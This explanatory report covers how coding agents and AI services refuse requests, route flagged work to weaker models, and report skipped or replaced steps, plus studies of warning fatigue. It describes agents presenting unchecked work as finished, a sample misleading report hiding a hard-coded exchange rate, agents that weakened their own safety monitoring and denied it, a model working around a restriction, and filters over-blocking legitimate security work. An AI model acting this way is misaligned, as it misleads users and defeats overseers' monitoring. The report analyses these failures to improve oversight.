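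Brief refusals were once the norm. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), OpenAI's older GPT-4o gave 144 refusals without a reason, and 72 percent of them were identical. Newer models varied their wording more and usually gave a reason. A brief refusal reveals little to an attacker and spares the user a lecture, but an honest developer can't tell from it which part of the request caused the problem or whether the model misunderstood the request.

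If the agent gives a reason, the engineer can correct a misunderstanding or take the exploit to a specialist. The third message is the most useful, because the service is now safer and the engineer knows what remains untested. This approach works only if the safe part of the task is useful on its own and the message plainly states what the agent left out. Without the message's last two sentences, the engineer might assume that the agent had tried the exploit and it had failed.

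A brief refusal still makes sense when a user announces a harmful purpose. OpenAI's policy is for the model to then decline politely and disengage, even if the user asked only for general information it could otherwise give.

### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI adopted a version of the third approach for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains the change with two prompts that asked for the same electrical details about setting off a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. An older model, o3, fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that opened by asking how to light a pyrogen at a distance. The older training had taught the model to judge the apparent intent of the request, so changing the wording was enough to get the details.

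The newer training judges the answer instead. The model first learns to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance without operational detail, and refusing with a short reason and some alternatives. OpenAI then trains it further with a reward for each response:

r = h · s

Here s is safety, from 0 for a severe policy violation to 1 for full compliance, and h is helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. A response can get a high h by doing what the user asked, or by clearly explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives.

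Because the two scores are multiplied, a high score on one can't make up for a zero on the other. In an invented example, a complete but dangerous answer (h = 1, s = 0) earns 0, a bare refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) earns 0.1, and a refusal with good alternatives (h = 0.5, s = 1) earns 0.5. A very helpful answer that includes some risky detail (h = 0.9, s = 0.5) earns 0.45, slightly less than the refusal with alternatives.

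Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and o3 with GPT-5. In the experimental pair, the model with the new training gave safer answers to prompts that could have had either a good or a bad purpose, and about equally safe answers to the rest. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on these ambiguous prompts and 10 points on malicious ones, but those two models also differed in many ways besides safety training.

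Between the experimental models, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain is due to the scale, on which a bare refusal scored lowest by definition and general safety advice scored 2. The human evaluation is better evidence. Reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the old model's in 30 percent, and rated the two about equally safe.

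These were conversations, not coding tasks, and the method may not carry over easily. General guidance on fireworks safety is still useful to someone organising a display, but a program written to be deliberately vague won't work. For a coding agent, the safe part will usually be a separate piece of work, such as the library update in the exploit example. The reward also treats transparency about what the answer leaves out as one part of helpfulness, with no score of its own, so a coding tool would do well to check for it separately.

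Other researchers try to improve the refusal itself. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model while it writes, so that it still declines a harmful request but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This would suit tasks like the ransomware request, where no part of the requested program is safe to supply.

### How people react to the wording

Several experiments have compared ways of refusing, but none of those described here involved coding. Participants dealt with chatbots or robots, and few had a project that depended on the answer.

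*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) reports two studies of how people judge a language model's refusals, one about technical limitations and the other about policy restrictions. The studies compared a brief refusal that gave no reason to factual, opinionated and diverting styles. People found the brief version the most frustrating and rated it lower for usefulness, appropriateness and relevance. They generally liked the diverting style.

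In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot answers each. Before each answer, participants read a question and a motive for asking it. For example, someone who wanted classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend a particular group. Each answer complied fully, complied partially, refused outright, refused with an explanation, or redirected the person to a related topic.

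People liked full compliance best, whatever the motive for the request. Of the other four responses, they preferred partial compliance, which lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as an outright refusal did. Explanations and redirection were rated between those two, with explanations slightly higher than redirection, especially on transparency.

Participants rated partial compliance well, but it was the least open of the four. Zheng and colleagues define it as a response that appears cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", with no statement that the model is refusing. The participants rated each answer straight away and never had to rely on it. A vague reply about jokes does little harm, but a developer who receives deliberately incomplete code may put it into a product. Redirection, which openly declines before offering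 something else, is closer to what a coding agent should do, though its lower ratings suggest that openness may reduce goodwill somewhat. Approval alone is therefore a poor measure of a refusal, and an experiment with developers should also test whether they know what is missing.

The strength of the language matters too. *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) argues that robots should phrase their rejections of unethical commands carefully. A central idea is face threat, the damage a remark does to someone's self-image, for example by accusing them of wrongdoing. A follow-up, *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* (Jackson, Williams and Smith, 2020), reports that people can find a robot too harsh, and like it less, if the face threat doesn't match the severity of the command. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) found further support for proportionate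 responses in a study of 200 online participants, which repeated earlier work done with a small group of students.

The commands in these studies were unethical, but many developers who trigger a filter have done nothing wrong. Software can't match its tone to an offence without determining whether there was one. A notice from an automatic filter should therefore describe what the filter did without accusing the developer.

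### Secretly doing worse work

Anthropic briefly tried a fourth approach, weakening the model's answers without telling the user. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for several subjects. Requests involving hacking or biology were openly passed to a weaker model. Fable still answered requests involving the development of leading language models, but Anthropic made those answers less effective by methods such as altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. The company disclosed this policy in a 319-page document about the model's safety, but users could not see when it applied to them.

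Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected roughly 30 percent or more of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than average, so the true share would be lower.

There is a serious case for secrecy, because an attacker who rewrites flagged prompts learns little from an answer that is only slightly worse. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said that people can probe visible safeguards, so it needs time to make them robust. It said it could aim invisible safeguards more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

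The argument against hiding a limit is that users can't respond to it. Someone who gets an open refusal can object, rephrase the request or use another tool. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that people can't report a false alarm they never see, so the provider loses complaints that would help it improve the filter. The filter's scope could also grow without anyone outside noticing. Hidden limits also affect people whose requests the filter never touched, because anyone doing similar work has to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. The essay says its author and several friends in AI safety research couldn't tell whether the limits covered their work, and hesitated to use Fable at all.

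The case against secrecy is especially strong in coding. A developer might deal with an open refusal in ten minutes. If the agent instead deliberately weakens the code without saying so, the developer could spend days looking for their own mistake, and colleagues may build on the code in the meantime. The essay also raises an awkward question for defenders of secrecy: why did Anthropic not use it for hacking, where the danger seems more urgent?

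After strong criticism from AI researchers, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. According to the June revision of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), requests about the development of leading models now go openly to an Opus model, like the others. A spokesperson told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that the change might cause more false alarms while Anthropic refined the filters. One reader of the essay soon reported a switch to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. This case is a good argument for notifying users, because the reader thought the work was still good and would not otherwise have noticed the switch.

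### False alarms in security work

Defending a system often involves the same code as attacking it, so security engineers are especially likely to trigger a cyber-safety filter. When OpenAI introduced verified access alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, it acknowledged that while it adjusted its monitors, they might affect developers and security professionals.

Anthropic added stricter filters to Opus 4.7 in April 2026. That month, an engineer asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new configuration options for Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares code. Claude Code replied that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy and linked to a form for verified access (*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, 2026). AppSec Santa (2026) describes a similar block when someone used Claude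 Code to analyze a worm that stole access tokens from Claude Code users.

SC Media reports more than 30 complaints that month about the filter blocking harmless content, including Russian prompts and teaching material for security courses. The complaints show that the filter also affected people outside security work, but they don't measure how often it was wrong, because users choose whether to complain.

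The April notice named the general category and gave a way to appeal, both of which a developer needs. But it also suggested that the engineer had broken the rules, the kind of miscalibrated harshness that the robot studies warn about. The notice for Fable 5, quoted in OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*, was gentler. It said that the safeguards had flagged something in the session, that this sometimes happens with "safe, normal conversations", and that Claude had switched to Opus 4.8. But it did not name the category, so a developer couldn't tell whether the security code or something else had triggered the safeguards.

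In other companies' tools, an appeal may not work. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a Cursor user whom the filter repeatedly blocked was told to "Try a less sensitive prompt". That advice is poor because the trigger may be in a file, and the developer may have no honest way to make the task sound less sensitive. The user then tried Anthropic's form, which sent them back to Cursor. A Cursor staff member replied that verified access was still in development and would go to enterprise teams first.

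OpenAI's notices are more neutral but less informative. In Codex, a developer may see a notice that a request needs additional safety checks, followed by "This content can't be shown" if the answer fails them. OpenAI explains on its help page that such a notice does not by itself mean it has found a violation. That reassurance would be more useful in the notice itself, because many developers won't open the help page.

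The current request may not be the reason for a check. After several risky-looking requests, OpenAI can temporarily check everything an account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. A developer who then asks for help with a web page might waste time searching that request for a problem, so the notice should make clear whether the check concerns the request or the account.

OpenAI asks developers who think a block is a mistake to send the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description without confidential data. A coding tool already has most of this information and could draft the report for the developer to approve.

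### When another model takes over

A filter may send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of blocking it. In Anthropic's apps and Claude Code, the developer sees a notice of the switch, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation. If the developer switches back, the filter may trigger again because the flagged request is still in the conversation.

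Anthropic also lets developers turn automatic switching off, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation. This suits work that needs the stronger model, but an unattended run could sit idle all night. With switching on, the run can continue, but a weaker model may write most of the code because of a single flagged file. The developer may be asleep when the notice of the switch appears, so the agent should also mention the switch in its final report.

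When software calls Anthropic's models directly and a request is blocked, the interface by default returns a category, such as "cyber", without trying another model. A coding tool's builders can add a fallback, but then they must also tell the developer about it. OpenAI offers a retry with the faster, less capable GPT-5.6 Luna and promises that this control "will not silently switch models". Elsewhere, OpenAI mentions messages telling users that it has routed a request to a fallback model, so developers don't always choose the change of model.

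### Verified access

Since the filter can't tell an attacker from a defender by the code alone, both companies let security professionals prove who they are in return for fewer blocks. The programmes have several tiers:

| Company and tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals |
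| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations only |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security tests and research | Organisations only |

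Verifying who is asking doesn't establish whether they may attack a particular server, so for Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Individuals can't apply for the higher tiers at either company, so an independent researcher with good reasons to write an exploit may have no way to get approval.

Anthropic warns that approved users may still have some permitted work blocked, and on its Enterprise plans an administrator has to assign the access first. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so the developer has to turn it on before sending a request. Even then, its GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. An approved engineer could easily blame a refusal on a failed application when it was caused by the Daybreak setting or the choice of model. A good notice would identify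 which of these caused the refusal.

The companies' own instructions can add to the confusion. Anthropic's programme page, updated in October 2026, includes Opus 5.5, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says Opus 5.5 is unavailable in the programme. The programme page is probably more current, but an engineer who reads only the other document might never apply.

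Approval also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though it warns that Red Team reviews are running late. If an applicant fails OpenAI's identity check, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule or explain the decision. The engineer with the vulnerable image library can't wait for approval if attackers are already using the flaw. Developers without verification can still use Anthropic's ordinary models to review code, fix known flaws and help sort security alerts, so the agent should finish the update now and leave the exploit for an approved team.

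## Reporting what was skipped or replaced

It is much harder for a developer to notice that an agent was blocked and finished the task another way than to notice that it stopped or asked a question. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to show an online shop's prices in euros, using the current rate from an exchange-rate service. The sandbox blocks the service's address, so the agent finds last month's rate in an old report, hard-codes it and runs the tests, which pass. It then writes, "The shop now shows prices in euros," without mentioning that it used a fixed rate from last month.

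The statement is true, but the developer will assume the shop looks up the rate every day. The prices are nearly right at first but become less accurate as the rate changes. Unless someone reads that line of code, the developer may learn of the error weeks later from an accountant.

### Automation surprise

Airline pilots had the same kind of misunderstanding as cockpit automation became more capable. Woods and Sarter (1998) combine their own studies of pilots with surveys and incident reports in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. They use the term "automation surprise", from *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997), for cases where the automation does something the crew didn't expect or fails to do something they expected.

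Well before the surprise, the crew believes the automation is set up to do one thing when it is set up to do another, and for a while the flight looks the same either way. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally missed the mismatch on the displays of the automation's state and noticed it when the plane did something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend. By then there may be little time to recover.

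AeroSafety World (2008), a Flight Safety Foundation magazine, gives an example from the modes that control a plane's vertical path. Research at Boeing showed that some pilots wrongly assume all of these modes take their target altitudes from the flight plan in the plane's computer. A pilot who believes this might expect the plane to level off at a planned altitude when the active mode is following a different target. The cockpit display shows which mode is active, but a pilot can read the mode's name and still misunderstand what it does.

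When pilots described such incidents, they asked what the automation was doing, why it was doing it and what it would do next. The shop's developer needs answers to the same questions. The shop is using a fixed exchange rate because the sandbox blocked the service, and it will keep using that rate until someone edits the code. The agent's message includes none of this. What the code will do next is the easiest part to forget and probably the most important, since the code keeps running long after the agent has finished.

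According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about its activities. An agent that replaces a blocked step can easily meet all three conditions. It chooses the replacement itself, the developer may not know which addresses the sandbox blocks, and the tests pass either way. The feedback is the easiest of the three to improve.

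The closest parallel in the cockpit is automation that compensates for a fault without alerting the crew. Ice or engine trouble can give a plane more lift on one side than the other, and the automation corrects for it. The crew may learn of the trouble only when the automation is close to the limit of what it can correct, and then have to take over unprepared. A human copilot would have mentioned that the plane was getting harder to control.

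An agent that works around one block after another should tell the developer it is having difficulty before it runs out of options. Woods and Sarter warn that alarms with a fixed threshold often sound too early or too late, and they recommend feedback that increases in stages. Claude Code uses a fixed threshold when it returns to permission prompts after three denials in a row. A tool could add an earlier stage, such as a status line that reads "Database blocked, testing on a sample file", and interrupt the developer only if that workaround fails too.

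Most surprises in coding are less serious than those in flying, because a developer can often revert a bad change the next day, while a pilot may have seconds to recover. But some harm remains after a revert, such as when customers have already paid the wrong price.

### Immediate notice, final report or log

The simplest policy, logging every substitution and leaving the developer to look it up, doesn't work. Woods and Sarter explain why by distinguishing the availability of data from observability, which depends on how much mental work it takes to get meaning from the data. The fixed exchange rate would be available somewhere in a log of 200 tool calls, but a developer who doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to search for it.

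Announcing every substitution at once would also fail, because developers would get more detail than they need. Woods and Sarter say that a sound played whenever a plane's automation adjusts the trim may give the crew too much information. They would rather signal that the automation is having trouble or taking extreme action. For coding agents, Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend making important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent accessed easier to find, instead of simply showing more information.

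A more useful test is what the developer would do differently if they knew about the substitution, and how soon they would need to do it:

| What the agent did after a block | What changes for the developer | Where to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Put a temporary file in a different folder, then deleted it | Nothing | Log |
| Installed the same package from the official registry | The project has a different download source | One line in the final report |
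| Tested on a sample file instead of the live database | The test is weaker evidence | Near the top of the final report |
| Wrote a fixed exchange rate into the code | Prices will become wrong | Top of the final report, or immediately if the code goes live automatically |
| Saved new orders in a separate table | Colleagues may already be using incomplete figures | Immediately |

Immediate notice makes sense when waiting would let the harm grow or take away a choice, or when the agent is about to build a lot of work on the substitute. If the agent plans to spend three hours on a discount system that depends on the fixed rate, it should tell the developer about the rate before it starts, even though nothing has gone live.

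A rough calculation supports putting doubtful cases in the final report rather than interrupting the developer. Suppose a developer who lacks a fact would lose an hour searching for the cause of a problem. A ten-minute interruption is worthwhile only if the chance that the developer will need the fact is at least one in six. A line that takes five seconds to read is worthwhile at a chance of one in 720. But thirty such lines could hide the one about the exchange rate, so the agent should group minor substitutions and leave out those that changed nothing.

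What the agent should do also depends on who blocked the original route. If a fixed rule or an automated reviewer did, a safer route usually needs only a line in the report. If the developer rejected an action, they may have meant to rule out more than that one command. Salerno and colleagues contrast forbidding an agent to read a password file with forbidding any action that requires the password. An agent often can't tell which the developer meant. If the new route might conflict with the broader meaning, the agent should ask before taking it. If it clearly doesn't, the agent can say so and continue, for example: "I won't read the password file. I'm using the test account instead, which doesn't need it." The developer has just answered a prompt and is probably still there, so the notice takes little of their time.

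Letting the agent sort its own substitutions is risky, because an agent that thought a fixed rate was good enough may also think it too minor to mention. To reduce this risk, the harness could give the agent its record of every blocked call before the run ends and require an explanation of what happened to each blocked step. The agent would still write the explanations, but it couldn't leave out a block by forgetting it. The record would miss actions the agent chose not to attempt, so the agent needs a standing instruction to report those.

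### The Model Spec on accounts of actions

OpenAI's Model Spec includes reporting in its rules on side effects. When an agent plans something irreversible, its precautions may include documenting what it did, explaining how to reverse or limit the effects, and keeping its work legible so that authorised people can monitor it and step in. For more on legibility, the Spec refers to its rule against lying, so OpenAI evidently regards clear reporting as partly a matter of honesty.

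Two other parts of the Spec apply even when the agent does nothing irreversible. First, a model that can't follow an instruction should normally say so explicitly and then try to follow the rest. The shop's developer asked for the current exchange rate, so the agent should have reported that it couldn't provide it. Second, models should minimise bad surprises, which the Spec defines as "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" from actions the user might not have intended. A fixed exchange rate that nobody knows about fits that definition.

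A readable report isn't necessarily complete, so an agent can sensibly meet its duty to report by putting the key points first and making the full audit trail available on request. The trail should identify each blocked call, the action that replaced it and the result, so that a developer who doubts a sentence in the summary can check it without reading the whole session.

In the Spec, OpenAI wants the scope of autonomy recorded in a partly structured form, with fields such as the allowed tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. The platform can then check and audit the agent's actions against that record, and the harness can use it to check the agent's account of them. If the scope for the shop task had included "exchange rates must come from the live service", software or a second reviewer could have compared the finished code with that line.

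The agreed scope also applies to subagents. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said you can't really perceive what subagents are doing. If a subagent hard-codes the exchange rate and reports only that its part is finished, the main agent may unintentionally mislead the developer. Subagents should report their substitutions to the main agent, which should include the important ones in its own report.

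### How often agents give a wrong account

The best evidence on agents' inaccurate accounts of their work comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents in 1,639 code repositories. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass discarded almost half of the candidates for lack of evidence. Human reviewers checked a sample of the remaining episodes and judged 93 percent of them genuine.

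Of the 16,118 episodes that remained, 22.6 percent involved an agent misreporting its own work. That is about 3,600 episodes, so the method found one in at most 18 percent of the sessions. Typically, the agent presented partial or unchecked work as finished. In one session, a developer asked an agent to recheck every item of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got a database error about a missing column.

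Hidden substitutions are probably most like the 27.6 percent of the inaccurate reports in which the agent had also violated an explicit constraint from the developer. In these cases, the agent reported that it had met a condition when the conversation showed that it hadn't.

Agents rarely corrected themselves. Only 9.3 percent of episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.5 percent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3.0 percent it corrected itself. The self-correction rate was higher, about 20 percent, among resolved episodes that involved badly formed commands and similar errors. Tang and colleagues explain that shell or tool output often exposes these errors immediately. A false claim of success produces no error message, which is a good reason to have the harness's records checked against the agent's claims.

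Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns of all kinds became less frequent per developer message, while inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Because the total fell, the larger share doesn't show that agents now misreport their work more often. The increase in share was not statistically significant within code editors or within terminals. Some of it may reflect the growing use of terminal agents, for which inaccurate reports made up 26.7 percent of episodes, compared with 20.4 percent in editors. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and apparent completion more than honest reporting. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with conversation logs.

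The study counts only the inaccurate reports that developers noticed and complained about in the conversation. In the shop example, the developer would probably thank the agent and close the session, so the substitution would never appear in the data. The true number of inaccurate reports is therefore probably higher, perhaps much higher. But the sessions came from people who chose to log their work in public and may not be typical. In 90.5 percent of the recorded episodes, the developer lost time or trust but the system suffered no damage, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse.

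Developers seem to know that they can't always rely on an agent's account. Besides the 62.6 percent who doubted agents' claims about their own actions, Salerno and colleagues found that 73.9 percent of respondents manually review an agent's changes and 67.0 percent check its reasoning or logs. Reviewing the changes would probably catch the fixed exchange rate, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent had tested its code on a sample file instead of the live database, because the finished code can look the same either way.

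Two reports from October 2026 show more serious failures. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents running on OpenAI's models weakened the company's safety monitoring in two incidents. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely denied to the user that it had weakened them. OpenAI said the behaviour could be a "benign" form of over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

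Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, among other unintended behaviour, cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data when it should have stopped. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. But a user who received only the data would have had no reason to think there had been a restriction.

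A few cases can't show how often agents behave this way. But the false denial shows that asking the agent what it did is not a sufficient check, so a developer who suspects a problem should look at the harness's record. Because OpenAI's incidents involved the monitoring itself, the agent also shouldn't be able to edit that record or switch off the recording.

### A final report for the import

In the import example, suppose the developer read the agent's message about the expired password, chose the recommended option and replied, "Done, I renewed it." The agent then tried to run the repaired import on the live database with last night's order file, and the automated reviewer blocked it. A reviewer that reads the developer's messages but not the agent's, as Claude Code's does, would have seen that someone renewed a password but not that the agent had proposed a live test.

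As a safer alternative, the agent logged in as `import_user` and compared the columns of the `orders` table with the script's output, without writing anything. Earlier, the reviewer had blocked the download of a date library from an unlisted site, and the agent had installed the same version from the official registry. The sandbox had also blocked a temporary file outside the project folder. It is now 17:30, and the next import is due at 02:00.

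A misleading report could be very short:

> The import is fixed. All four tests pass, and the login to the live database works.

The tests do pass and the login does work. But the two facts together suggest that the agent tried the import on the live database, and "fixed" claims more than the agent has checked. The developer would go home believing that the script had passed a live test. This report would be better:

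> Tonight's 02:00 import should work, but the repaired script has not yet saved any orders to the live database. Last night's 412 orders are still missing.
>
> To test it now and load the missing orders, reply: "Run `import_orders.py` on last night's file against the live database."
>
> **Changed**
> - `import_orders.py` now reads the supplier's new date format. Four tests pass on a sample file.
>
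> **Replaced**
> - Live test: the automated reviewer blocked it under the rule "Production Write" and gave no further reason. I checked the login and the table's columns instead. This would not catch an error that occurs only when the database saves an order.
> - Date library: the reviewer blocked a download from an unlisted site. I installed the same version from the official Python registry.
>
> **Not touched**
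> - I did not use the administrator credential in `config/prod.env` or change any data in the live database.
>
> **To undo:** revert commit `4e1c9a2`, which contains all the changes.
>
> **Full record:** 64 tool calls, 3 blocked

The first paragraph answers the question about the future, which the short version leaves open. It also mentions the missing orders, because the developer could otherwise take a successful import tonight to mean that the data is complete. The entry about the live test names the blocked step, the replacement and what the replacement can't show. Without that last part, the developer would have to work out why a check of the columns is weaker than a real import.

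The temporary file appears only in the full record, as one of the three blocked calls. The library gets a single entry because someone may later need to know where it came from. The agent didn't need to interrupt the developer about either of them. It didn't need to interrupt about the blocked live test either, because the run ended while the developer could still act on the report. If the agent had expected to keep working until midnight, it should have sent the first two paragraphs of the report as soon as the reviewer blocked the test.

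The suggested reply lets the developer change one decision without taking over the whole job. Woods and Sarter point out that seeing a machine's reasoning is of limited use to people who can influence the machine only by taking over by hand. Here, the developer can approve the live run with one sentence naming the exact action, and that sentence may also give the reviewer the authorisation it lacked. If the run fails, the developer still has more than eight hours to find the cause before the next import.

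## Why frequent prompts lose their effect

The final report for the import helps only if the developer reads it. By 17:30, they may have answered dozens of permission prompts, nearly all about harmless commands. People pay less attention to a signal as it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. In coding tools, habituation can lead to approval fatigue, in which developers get so many permission prompts that they approve them without reading them.

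Approval fatigue makes the agent's questions less useful. Developers may also start to ignore notices about declined actions, because habituation can spread from one kind of message to others that look like it. If a notice about a blocked login resembles forty earlier notices about temporary files, developers will probably give it no more attention than they gave those.

### Evidence from web browsers

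In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to 25,405,944 security warnings in Chrome and Firefox during normal browsing, mostly in May and June 2013. These people had agreed to share usage data. The table gives the share of warnings they dismissed to continue to the website.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
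| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't confirm that the connection is private | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings of the first two kinds, which were nearly always correct, so habituation isn't inevitable at every level of exposure. In both browsers, people dismissed connection warnings most often. These warnings often mean only that the site's owner has configured it badly.

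People were most likely to continue past Chrome's most common type of connection warning, and they did so fastest. This type made up 56 percent of connection warnings. People continued past 81.8 percent of them, taking 1.7 seconds or less in about half of those cases. Warnings about expired certificates made up 17.6 percent. People continued past 57.4 percent of them, taking 2.7 seconds or less in about half of those cases. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue, but the warnings weren't randomly assigned, and the most common type may also have been the least informative.

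Technical skill may not make people more likely to heed warnings. Linux users continued past 34.8 percent of Firefox's warnings about fake sites, compared with 8.9 percent for Windows users. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and using Linux is only a rough sign of skill, but these figures give no reason to assume that developers are unusually careful.

### How attention falls with repetition

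Brain scans suggest that people start to habituate to warnings almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional MRI to scan people as they repeatedly saw the same warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically after the second exposure and fell further after that, according to the study's abstract, quoted by Schneier (2015) in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*. In related work, Anderson, Vance and colleagues conclude that habituation is "a natural consequence of how the brain works" and not a sign of laziness. If so, telling developers to concentrate is unlikely to help for long.

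Brain activity can fall without decisions getting worse, so *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) included a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings while installing apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed. In a separate five-day experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

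Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested whether people who had grown used to a dialog box would notice an important change in it. They asked participants to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. At first, "Yes" was the only available answer, and a line of text counted the dialogs so far. Halfway through, the text changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. Only 14 percent of people with an ordinary dialog pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared, although finishing early would have earned them full pay for less work. A group that had seen the dialog only 22 times did no better, at 13 percent.

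That experiment had no group with little exposure, so it couldn't show how much of the failure came from repetition. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added such a group and found that with heavier exposure, the share who responded to the change fell to about a third. Neither experiment involved a real security decision, and few developers answer prompts at that speed, but a long coding session can easily include 22 prompts.

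Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied how primary care clinicians responded to automated reminders in patients' records during their normal work. Clinicians became about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in a visit, and repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance. However, the researchers found no decline over time in responses to a newly introduced alert. Uninformative repeats may therefore do more harm than exposure alone, which is a reason to remove repeats from a coding tool first.

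### What approval rates can and can't show

Users of coding agents approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of them, and in August it reported 97 percent. Giri and Raina report an approval rate of 97.1 percent for a week of interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line tool, which prompted for permission before 15.8 percent of tool calls.

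These rates alone don't prove that users are inattentive, because most requests are probably safe. Suppose a fully informed developer would reject a share b of requests, and an actual developer catches a share q of those. If the developer never rejects a good request, the approval rate is

1 − q·b

An approval rate of 97 percent could come from an attentive developer who catches every bad request when 3 percent are bad (q = 1, b = 0.03), or from an inattentive one who catches a fifth of them when 15 percent are bad (q = 0.2, b = 0.15). The rise from 93 to 97 percent is also ambiguous, since the agents may have started making better requests.

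Repeated questions can push the dismissal rate up further. Chrome showed its connection warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered that a user had accepted a site. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. That person would dismiss 50 percent of warnings in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome after making the same two choices. Similarly, a coding tool that asks before every test run gets an approval each time.

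Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more than commands, which is plausible, and the rate does show that users say no when they disagree. But a plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it only to change one of them, so even someone who read every prompt carefully would probably reject more plans than commands.

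*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient overall.

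That comparison can't rule out that the agents' code got better, which would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. The rise in approvals tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against this explanation. Yu and colleagues favour habituation but acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality directly.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6 percent of developers said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee said there was no way to go through them all.

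### One dangerous command per session

Planting a dangerous request avoids the ambiguity of approval rates, because the researchers know the right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run if the tester approved it.

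The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Claude Code's automated reviewer, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 |

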